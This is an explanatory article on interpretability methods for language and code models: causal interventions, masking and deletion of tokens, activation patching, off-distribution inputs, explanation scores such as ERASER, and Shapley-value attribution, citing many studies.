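# What counts as a valid intervention on text and programs when explaining a model

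## What it means to intervene on text or code

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns more text or, if trained as a classifier, a label such as "positive" or "negative". The text may be English or a computer program. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. Training sets its millions or billions of numerical weights, and reading them explains little. So to find out why a model gave a certain output, researchers usually change something, run the model again and compare the outputs. They might blank out a word, rename a variable in a program, or overwrite some of the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.

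A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention. When the change is to the input, the altered text is called a counterfactual input, and the researcher compares the model's output on it with the output on the original. Controlled experiments follow the same logic, and they work best when the experimenter can change one variable slightly and hold the rest fixed. Text and code have no variables that can be adjusted this way. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad", and most random edits to a sentence or a program produce something that nobody would write. It is often unclear whether a model's response to such an input explains anything about its response to ordinary text.

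### Setting a variable and observing it

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, separates observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a medical example with invented numbers. Blood carries two kinds of cholesterol: HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In their population 20% of people have high HDL. Among people with heart disease the share is only about 7%, because HDL protects. Now imagine an experimenter who could give people heart disease at random. In that group 20% would still have high HDL, since the disease does nothing to HDL. The standard notation keeps the two quantities apart:

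- P(high HDL | disease) = 0.07, the share among people observed to have the disease;
- P(high HDL | do(disease)) = 0.20, the share when someone imposes the disease from outside.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for holding a variable constant.

The same idea applies to neural networks almost unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, meaning a function that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the others alone. Everything downstream is then recomputed using the new value. The variable can be an input token or a number inside the network.

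Observation alone would mislead here for the same reason as in medicine. Film reviews that contain the word "masterpiece" tend to contain other praise too, so we can't tell from a classifier's high scores on those reviews what the one word contributes. We can find out by swapping the word and keeping the rest of the review fixed. The swap is easy to carry out. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set the parts of a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Choosing a change whose result means something is still hard.

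### No small steps

A photograph with one pixel slightly brightened is still a photograph. Many explanation methods for image models rely on this. They compute the gradient, which measures the rate at which the output changes as each pixel value changes slightly, and treat a large gradient as a sign that the pixel matters.

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient measures how the model's output changes with a tiny shift in these numbers, but a slightly shifted embedding belongs to no token, so no sentence corresponds to it. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, say that only combinations of tokens can occur as data, so every other point in the embedding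 space has likelihood zero. They argue that the model's behaviour at those points need not have any bearing on its decisions about real text, and that explanation methods for language should therefore not rely on gradients.

Their premise is hard to dispute, but their conclusion goes further than it has to. A gradient computed at a real sentence accurately describes the network at that sentence. It doesn't guarantee what happens when "failure" replaces "masterpiece", because that is a large change and the network's function may curve anywhere between the two words. Researchers can measure the error in a gradient-based estimate by making the swap and comparing the results. In practice, they still use gradients as a quick first pass. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a fast gradient-based approximation for large models, where trying every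 swap takes too long.

The alternative is to change whole tokens. Masking removes a token's content by deleting the token, replacing it with a placeholder or a vector of zeros, or blocking the rest of the network's access to it. Resampling replaces a token, or a larger unit, with another draw from a stated distribution. Both produce inputs that the network can process, but masking in particular tends to produce very unlikely ones. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which the classifier rates as negative, so the word seems responsible for the positive label. But deleting "a" could have the same effect. In a negative review, deleting even the harshest word would change nothing, because the broken grammar would itself produce a negative label. The words'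 importance scores would then reflect how the classifier handles syntax. Harbecke and Alt propose filling the gap with words that are likely under a separate language model, such as "classic" or "failure".

### Tokens constrain one another

Intervening on text is difficult partly because its tokens depend on each other. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses the plural of "keys" in "The keys near the cabinet are". Changing only that word gives "The key near the cabinet are". If the model's output changes, the cause could be the singular noun or the mismatch between noun and verb. Changing "are" to "is" as well fixes the grammar, but then two words differ from the original.

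When a model predicts the next word, researchers can avoid ungrammatical inputs by ending the text before the verb. For example, "The keys near the cabinet" and "The key near the cabinet" are both good English. They form a minimal pair, two natural inputs that differ in one controlled respect, and researchers can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" after each. This method doesn't work for a classifier that needs the complete sentence.

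Two texts that differ by only one word may differ by more than one token. If one name is a single token and another is three, swapping them also shifts every later token to a new position. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that judge text and images together, therefore uses a pair of texts for token-by-token interventions only if both have the same number of tokens and differ at exactly one position.

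Programs are stricter than English. Here is one in the language Python:

```
price = 20
tax = price * 0.1
print(price + tax)
```

If a researcher renames the variable "price" to "cost" only in the first line of a Python program, the second line refers to a variable that does not exist, and Python stops with an error. To keep the program working, the researcher has to rename all three occurrences together, which changes one variable but three tokens. This is an example of a semantics-preserving transformation, an edit that leaves a program's behaviour, or a text's meaning, the same.

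The right edit depends on the question. Testing whether a model relies on informative names calls for consistent renaming, while testing whether it notices undefined variables calls for a program broken by one. Both edits change more than one property. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) shows why no edit can change only one. Any two properties of a program combine into further properties, so an edit that affects one affects others, and a researcher can at best keep the set of changed properties minimal.

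### Instructions with more than one meaning

So far the target has been a particular token or variable. Researchers often care about something less concrete, such as how polite a text is or whether a patient is a woman. An instruction to change only such a property may not specify a single edit.

In the cholesterol example, suppose doctors don't know about HDL and LDL and measure only total cholesterol. A medium total can come from low HDL with high LDL, or from high HDL with low LDL. With Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, the first combination gives a heart-disease risk of 80% and the second 10%, compared with about 48% in the population at large. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore do great harm or great good. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when fixing a variable's value leaves the underlying causes undetermined. To be honest about this ambiguity, researchers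 would have to report the whole range, say they can't tell, or weight the possibilities openly. A randomised trial would instead give a single figure, with no sign that it depended on which diet or drug the doctors used.

Ambiguity is harmless when every way of setting the variable has the same effect. In a variant of the example, medium total cholesterol gives a 30% risk of heart disease however it comes about, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on a disease that depends on HDL alone is still ambiguous. Dong concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest.

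*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to define the effect of an ambiguous instruction. In its example, one cheap insurance plan pays 90% of claims and another pays 10%, so "buy a cheap plan" has no single effect until someone specifies how often it means each plan. At a company that sells the 90% plan four times as often as the other, a cheap plan pays 74% of claims on average. At a company with the opposite mix, it pays 26%.

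Epidemiologists have debated whether ambiguous causes should count as causes. Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same body mass index with different chances of dying. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that they had confused a state with the means of reaching it. For Pearl, do(obesity = x) means a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and disturbs nothing else, so its effect is the same however the person got there. Pearl concedes that body mass index is a coarse proxy for obesity, which would take many measurements to describe. Pearl's framework also allows a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", to have a range of effects.

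For language models, each side is right about a different level. Setting the second token of a sentence to "key" is a minimal intervention in Pearl's sense, and anyone with a computer can perform it, whereas Pearl has to assign the surgery on obesity to "Lady Nature". Setting a text's politeness is more like setting body mass index. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about prompts, the texts people give to a model. The edit is unambiguous as a change of tokens, but the shift in meaning it produces is underdetermined, because any change of wording also changes the vocabulary and syntax.

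In a test on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed the answer in 14.1%. Because the two rates are so close, the first cannot support a claim that the model is especially sensitive to gender. It does not show that the model ignores gender either. A gender swap might push answers consistently one way while rewording changes them in no consistent direction, and a count of changed answers would miss the difference.

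### Natural compared with what

Researchers often call an input on-distribution (natural for the model) or off-distribution, but these terms mean little unless they say which distribution they mean.

Whether a text is on-distribution depends on which distribution is meant. A misspelt forum post is on-distribution for a model trained on the web if the distribution is the training data, but probably off-distribution if it is the model's own output, since current models rarely misspell unless someone asks them to. Classifiers add a complication because they are usually general language models that were then trained on one narrow task. A plain sentence about tax law may be familiar from the first stage of training but unlike anything in the second, which perhaps held only film reviews. When Harbecke and Alt call a replacement word likely, they rely on a separate model's estimate, and the classifier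 under study might have seen quite different text.

A researcher studying one attribute of a text must also decide what the rest of the text should look like, because attributes often occur together. Funny passages in film scripts, for instance, are also likely to be cheerful. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines the isolated effect of humour as the average difference between texts with and without it when the remaining language comes from the same distribution in both groups. The natural effect lets the remaining language vary as it usually does, so the effect of humour includes some of the effect of cheerfulness. *Text-Transport* (2023) prefers the natural effect, arguing that optimism, for example, almost always comes with positive emotion and that its effect without positive emotion is hard to interpret. Both papers study human readers,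 but the same choice arises when the reader is a model. The isolated effect can also differ depending on whether the remaining language is typical of the whole collection or only of the texts that have the attribute.

The last distribution to keep apart lies inside the network.

### Changing the network's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which later layers build on. The input normally determines these activations, but a researcher can pause the computation, overwrite some of them and let it continue.

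Ablation overwrites a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zeros or an average over many texts. Activation patching instead uses a value taken or computed from other runs of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activations in one place, such as the output of one layer, with the saved ones. The later layers compute from the modified activations. If "Paris" becomes more probable and "Rome" less, the replaced activations carried information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the procedure layer by layer shows where that information is.

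The second prompt determines which components the patch can identify. Both prompts here are in English and concern a location, so the patch cannot show which parts of the network process English or locations. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show which parts process the language. Zeroing out a component disrupts everything it does, including any processing of language or location. Patching is more precise, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result is evidence only about the chosen prompts.

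Patching between two natural prompts can produce an internal state that no natural prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple example. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and ordinary inputs always produce points within a circle of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first number from one with the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. No ordinary input produces this pair, even though each number is ordinary on its own. Given enough patches, the same happens for nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

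One way to check for this is to compare patched activations with the spread among untouched ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models arrive at the confidence they state in an answer, made this comparison in Google's Gemma 3, using activations from 3,000 ordinary trials. Interventions at one position in the text changed the stated confidence far more than interventions at the next position, although both moved the activations about equally far from their original values, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The check is rough because it used the angle and length of the altered activations relative to the originals, and an activation can pass on both measures while pointing in a direction that no ordinary input produces.

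### Three questions for any intervention

Whether an intervention supports a conclusion about a model comes down to three questions.

1. What changed?
2. Is the result natural for this model?
3. Which claim does it support?

An answer to the first question lists everything that changed, including unintended changes. An intervention has high specificity if it changes only the property under study, and a change to any other property is an off-target change. In "The key near the cabinet are", the grammatical clash between "key" and "are" is an off-target change. Answering the second question requires naming a reference distribution, and for a patch, the question applies to the activations as well as the prompts.

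How much the first two questions matter depends on the third. Some claims hold however strange the edited text is. The claim that a model labels "It's a ." negative is one example, and it may be useful to a developer worried about garbled input. But the garbled sentence is poor evidence that the model relies on "masterpiece" when it processes ordinary reviews. Claims about the natural mechanism, the computation that a model performs on ordinary inputs with no intervention, need even stronger evidence. A patch may produce the predicted output through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) sets out to establish which interventions mislead in this way, and scores methods for detecting them.

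The same patch can be sound evidence for one claim and worthless for another. Grant and colleagues consider a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights. Some changes to the input cancel out when the layer adds up the products, leaving its output unchanged. An unnatural change of this kind doesn't undermine a claim about what the layer computes as a whole, but it can invalidate a claim about what a single weight contributes, because the individual products have changed.

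The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply correct information. Copying A's activation from a successful run into a failed one improves nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying it from the failed run into the successful one breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first experiment as testing whether A is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second as testing whether A is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who ran only the first would wrongly conclude that A plays no part. Most published effects are also averages over many such tests, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the choice of prompts and components to test as part of the claim. For example, an average over prompts about European landmarks is evidence about prompts of that kind.

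## Masking and deleting words in a text classifier

To find out whether a text classifier relies on a word, a researcher can remove the word and see whether the classifier's confidence drops. Explanations based on this test usually give each word an importance score. Researchers also use removal to check importance scores from any method, since removing high-scoring words should change the output more than removing others. But there are many ways to remove a word, and they produce different results.

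### Scoring an explanation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that researchers still use widely. Let x be the full text, r the words that an explanation picks out, and f the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it chose for x. Then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r);
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

If r contains the words the classifier relied on, removing them should lower its confidence a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. Keeping only those words should hardly lower its confidence, so a low sufficiency score is good. When an explanation ranks every word instead of picking some out, DeYoung and colleagues compute the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average them. One method that produces such a ranking is LIME, which fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies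 of the text. On film reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.058 for a random ranking.

Neither formula specifies how to remove a word. DeYoung and colleagues delete it. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show in *Robust Infidelity* how much this choice can matter. A classifier rates the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99.1% confidence. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the token for an unknown word lowers this to 71.7%, but deleting them lowers it only to 88.0%. The same explanation therefore has a comprehensiveness of 27.4 points with replacement and 11.1 points with deletion.

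The sufficiency score is also misleading here. When everything except "words" is removed, the classifier is still 94.6% confident that the text is positive. This gives "words" a sufficiency score of 4.5 points, so a neutral noun seems to explain the positive rating almost completely. The classifier probably just tends to answer "positive" when the text contains almost no evidence.

### Lost information or strange input

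Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, described the underlying problem for image classifiers. Removing part of an input may lower accuracy because it removes useful information, or because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with the average colour, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

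The remaining tenth of the pixels held a lot of information, so lost information alone can't explain the collapse. The 63-point gap is an inexact measure of strangeness, because the new classifiers may have learned to use scattered pixels in ways that the original never did.

Hooker and colleagues turned this procedure into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new classifier, and measures how far accuracy falls. They checked it on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even while they were removing only uninformative features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the classifier, accuracy held steady until they began removing informative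 features.

ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different model from the one that needs explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A new model trained without the first can learn to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that processing an explanation in ways that cannot add information about the model often improves its ROAR score. They trace this to a bias towards blurry masks.

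### What the random seed contributes

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say that Hooker and colleagues' objection needs a stronger argument. For one fixed model, they write, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". The researcher replaced some words, and this changed the output. The question of what the model would have done if masked text had been familiar is about another model, with different training.

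Their own objection is about what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who reads that "masterpiece" was important to a classifier expects to learn how the classifier learned to treat that word as evidence. If the score depends heavily on something else, the explanation is "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

They illustrate this with BERT, a language model that learned by guessing words hidden behind a special mask token. In their example, BERT is trained to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. Removing a word means replacing it with the mask token, so each word's importance is f(word) − f(mask token). The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the training data don't specify what the classifier should output for it.

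Suppose two classifiers both rate "superb" as positive with 95% confidence, but one gives the mask token 90% and the other gives it 20%. Masking "superb" then assigns it an importance of 5 points in the first classifier and 75 in the second, even if their outputs match for every word in the dictionary. The classifiers might differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples.

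BERT's earlier training did teach it something about the mask token. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that such training usually hides only 12 or 15% of the words in a text, and that later training on a classification task is likely to make the model forget the token. The classifier's output for masked text is a poor guide to what it learned from its labelled examples, though it isn't random.

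The concession and the objection are compatible because one is about how this classifier responds to masked text and the other is about what it learned from ordinary text.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods. One of them works on attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens.

| Method | Effect on "masterpiece" in "It's a masterpiece." |
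| --- | --- |
| Mask token | The mask token takes the word's place. |
| Zero vector | A list of zeros replaces the word's embedding. |
| Deletion | The word disappears and the full stop moves forward. |
| Attention masking | The word keeps its position, but other tokens can't use it. |
| Infilling | Another model proposes likely words, and the classifier's outputs for them are combined. |

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT and ten of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on each of two datasets, using a different seed for each copy. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, using several removal methods, and measured accuracy. Since every method removed the same tokens,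 they attributed differences in accuracy to how off-distribution the resulting inputs were.

The mask token and attention masking did best. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points less accurate than the mask token. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, deletion was up to 4.72 points behind attention masking. Infilling was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

The result for infilling is surprising, since the method is supposed to produce natural text. An uneven comparison may be part of the explanation. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took the majority of the ten predictions. They drew only one set for infilling because it is much slower. A majority vote is less affected by a single draw that happens to remove the decisive word.

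Accuracy is also the wrong measure for infilling, because the experiment counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the label of the original text. Suppose the original is a positive review and the other model fills the gap in "It's a ..." with "failure". The result is a natural negative review, and a classifier that labels it negative is right, but the experiment records an error. Unlike deletion, which only removes evidence, infilling can add evidence for the wrong label. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that infilled text is unnatural, though it may be, especially when 80% of the original is missing and the other model has little to work from.

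The comparison among the other four methods is sounder, because they all got ten draws and none of them adds new words. It supports using the mask token or attention masking for a classifier with ordinary training.

### Masking that resembles an attack

Some researchers use removal to compare models as well as explanations. They mask words in order of importance until the predicted label changes, and consider a model easier to interpret if its label changes after fewer words. Crothers and colleagues tested this practice on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, masking words with the unknown-word token. Their score, called fidelity, is one minus the average share of words they had to mask to change the label.

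The two classifiers performed almost equally well on a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, with F1 scores (a standard measure of classification quality) of 90.3 and 90.7. But BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. RoBERTa kept the same label for 86% of the comments no matter how many words were removed, compared with 9% for BERT.

About 91% of these comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment does not make it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged labels were therefore usually correct, but they lowered its score.

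Accuracy also fails as a measure of naturalness here, in the opposite direction from infilling. A classifier that labels almost everything "not toxic" stays accurate on a comment consisting only of unknown-word tokens, even though that comment is clearly unnatural.

Masking can resemble an adversarial attack, an edit designed to change a model's output without changing the correct answer. Crothers and colleagues give the example of a news report about a recall vote in Venezuela that a BERT classifier labels as world news. Either replacing "vote" with "election" or masking it changes the label to business news. This change looks like a weakness in the classifier when the replacement causes it, but raises the classifier's fidelity score when masking does.

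They also looked at the classifiers' internal representations. In film-review sentences of about 12 tokens, masking just two important tokens moved the representation far from those of ordinary sentences. The representations of longer Wikipedia comments moved less per masked word, but changing the comments' label took far more masking, on average about 70% of the words for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. The score therefore often depends on predictions made from heavily damaged text.

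Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use masking scores to compare explanations of the same model but shouldn't use them to rank different models by interpretability. In their film-review example, changing the removal method can more than double a score, so a ranking of explanations is more convincing if it holds under several methods.

### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the classifier on masked text as well. For each training text, they add a copy with only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens left and give it the same label as the original. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by about 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. The output for masked text also becomes easier to interpret, because a classifier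 trained this way learns roughly how probable each label is given the remaining words.

Training on masked text also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues searched for explanations by trying hundreds of random sets of words and keeping the best. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the explanations they found had an average comprehensiveness of 55.78 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.62 for classifiers trained on masked text. On SNLI, sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38 with masked training. A negative value means the classifier was more confident with a few words than with the whole text.

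Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar input makes it easier to find some set of words that pushes confidence to 0 or 1. On this view, the ordinary classifiers' better scores are partly an artefact. That is plausible, but the scores can't prove it, because the two kinds of classifier are different models. Training with missing words may make a classifier rely on more of the text, which would lower comprehensiveness for a legitimate reason.

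Madsen and colleagues developed a more flexible version that leaves half of each training batch unmasked and masks the other half at random rates between 0 and 100%. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no overall loss of ordinary performance, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

Masking words can lower a classifier's accuracy by removing information or by producing input unlike the text the classifier was trained on. Their simplest test separates these causes by masking every word, which leaves only the length of the text. A classifier can still match the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, since that requires no information about the text. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than this baseline. Lost information can't explain that, so the masked input itself must have misled them. Classifiers trained on masked text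 reached the baseline.

Madsen and colleagues also applied a statistical test to the classifiers' internal activations. After masked training, the test almost never flagged masked text as off-distribution. However, the reference distribution included masked text, so passing the test shows that an input resembles the masked training examples, not that it resembles a real review.

Explanations that work by masking did best with these classifiers. On SST-2, masking one word at a time scored 51.6 and a simple gradient method scored 12.2, where the score measures how much faster performance falls than under random masking. Madsen and colleagues expected this, because masked text is no longer unusual input for the classifier. The test also favours these methods because they measure almost the same thing as the test does.

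Masked training suits a developer who has not yet released a classifier, because the developer can train it on masked text and deploy that same model. The explanations then describe the model that people use. If a classifier is already in use, retraining it creates a different model, and the explanations describe that model instead of the original.

### Generative models without a mask token

Models such as Meta's Llama learn to generate text by predicting each token from the ones before it, not by filling in hidden words, so they generally have no mask token. Researchers have had to use substitutes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses the padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a common length. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) allows a zero vector, an average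 embedding or a special marker, and seems to treat the choice as unimportant. Hase and colleagues' results for BERT are a reason to think the choice matters.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) puts a mask token into the inputs of generative models and asserts that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa count against this. Both models were pretrained with a mask token, yet after ordinary training as classifiers, their predictions on heavily masked text were still unreliable. There is even less reason to expect a generative model to treat a mask token as a neutral gap if it was never trained with one.

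Blocking attention avoids the need for a placeholder. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) prevents the rest of the model from attending to the removed token. Deleting the token would shift every later token to a new position and might change how the software splits the text. Blocking attention avoids both off-target changes but leaves a gap in the sequence of positions, which the model may not have seen in training either.

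*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces tokens with zero vectors, then repeats the test with padding tokens. This check matters because the differences between explanation methods can be small. In one test, the paper removes the most influential tokens from a passage and measures how far the log-probability of the correct last word falls. For a small Llama model, random removal scored −0.26, a standard gradient method −1.28 and the paper's best methods −1.32. A different way of removing tokens could easily reverse the order of the last two.

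The number of words removed can also distort a comparison between explanation methods. Some metrics treat a word's importance as the probability of keeping it, so a word with an importance of 0.9 keeps its embedding 90% of the time and otherwise has it replaced with zeros. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods that give every word high importance. On a 100-word text, a method with an average importance of 0.6 keeps about 60 words and one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20, so the first may do better on sufficiency simply because more of the text remains.

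They raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to about 0.36. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the inputs more natural, because each random draw still leaves some words intact and replaces the others with zeros, as in ordinary zero-vector removal.

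Huang and Chan also separate two effects of removing a word. The word's content disappears, and the model redistributes its attention among the remaining words. To isolate the first effect, they run a version of the test with attention fixed at its values for the original text. This makes the intervention more specific, but it combines attention from the original text with content from the edited text, and ordinary inputs may not produce that combination.

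*Noiser* (2025) adds noise to word embeddings instead of removing words. It limits the noise so that the model's original prediction doesn't change, with the aim of keeping the input on-distribution. But an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the input is on-distribution, since RoBERTa's labels also stayed stable for fully masked comments.

Another option is to correct the outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure how removal shifts the overall mix of predictions. Their measure is the sum over labels of q(c) × log(q(c)/p(c)), where p(c) is the share of ordinary inputs that get label c and q(c) is the share of masked inputs that do. It is zero when the two mixes are the same. If a model splits ordinary inputs evenly between two labels but gives 90% of masked inputs the first label, the value is about 0.37, using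 natural logarithms.

They then fit a simple linear correction to the model's output scores so that its prediction for a masked input matches its prediction for the original. The model stays unchanged. They tested this on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction consistently reduced the bias and was competitive with retraining.

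Sridhar and colleagues infer that the bias is often superficial. The correction shows that much of the shift is easy to undo, but an even mix of labels isn't always the right target. Removing insults from toxic comments should produce more "not toxic" predictions. The correction also learns to recover the original answer even when the removed words decided it, so the explanation describes the model and the correction together.

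For models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues mention the simpler option of replacing the word with "REDACTED" and telling the model that the text may contain redactions. Some real documents contain redactions, so this is probably closer to the training data than a row of zeros. But people usually redact names, secrets and other sensitive details, so the placeholder may give the model a hint about the missing word.

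## Shapley values and the dispute over inputs that never occur

Researchers who mask words mostly see unfamiliar input as a source of error, but there is a good argument for using it. If two tokens always occur together, ordinary inputs can't show which of them a model uses. To find out, a researcher has to separate them, which creates an input that never occurs. Researchers have argued at length about whether to use such inputs when computing Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input.

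### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide a team's earnings fairly among its players. Imagine the players joining one at a time. Each arrival changes the earnings by some amount, and a player's Shapley value is that amount averaged over every possible order of joining. To explain a model, researchers treat the tokens as players and the model's output as the earnings. Let v(S) be the output when the model has only the tokens in the set S. With two tokens there are only two orders, so:

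- credit for token 1 = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)];
- credit for token 2 = ½ [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(1)].

The credits add up to v(all) − v(none), and a token that never changes v gets zero credit. Tokens that contribute equally get equal credit, and if two games are added together, each token's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games. Shapley proved that only one rule has all four properties.

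The proof leaves open what v should be. A model needs a complete input, so something has to stand in for the absent tokens. Researchers mainly use two methods, where E stands for an average:

- Interventional filling draws the absent tokens from their overall distribution, whatever the kept tokens are: v(S) = E[f(kept tokens, random others)].
- Conditional filling draws them only from inputs that contain the kept tokens: v(S) = E[f(input), given the kept tokens].

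Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent, which the tokens of a text are not.

### Two models that agree on all real data

An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference. Each program has one pair of brackets, which always match. Half the programs use round brackets and half use square ones. The variable x1 represents the opening bracket and x2 the closing one, with 1 for round and 0 for square.

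The model f = x1 depends only on the opening bracket. The model g = x1 × x2 outputs 1 only if both brackets are round. The two models give the same output on every real program and differ only on (1,0), a round bracket closed by a square one, where f gives 1 and g gives 0.

The table explains the output of each model on (1,1).

| Tokens kept | f, interventional | f, conditional | g, interventional | g, conditional |
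| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opening bracket | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Closing bracket | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Credits (opening, closing)** | **0.5, 0** | **0.25, 0.25** | **0.25, 0.25** | **0.25, 0.25** |

When only the opening bracket remains, interventional filling produces (1,1) half the time and (1,0) the other half. On both inputs f outputs 1, while g averages 0.5 across them. Conditional filling always restores the round closing bracket, so both models output 1.

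Interventional filling correctly gives the closing bracket no credit in f. Conditional filling gives it half the credit, even though f ignores it. Like any method that stays on the distribution, conditional filling can't distinguish f from g, because it runs them only on inputs where they agree. This is a strong reason not to insist on natural inputs, since here they can't reveal whether a model uses one token or both.

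Interventional credits lose information too. The model h = (x1 + x2)/2 also agrees with f on all real programs, and it has the same interventional credits as g, 0.25 for each input, even though h outputs 0.5 for (1,0) and g outputs 0. A researcher who wants to tell these models apart would do better to report their outputs on (1,0).

The credits also depend on how absent brackets are filled in. When both are absent, the interventional method in the table draws them as a matching pair. Some versions draw each bracket separately, which lowers v(none) for g to 0.25 and raises g's credits to 0.375 each. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated separate drawing the clearest, although it produces an even larger number of impossible inputs.

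### The case for impossible inputs

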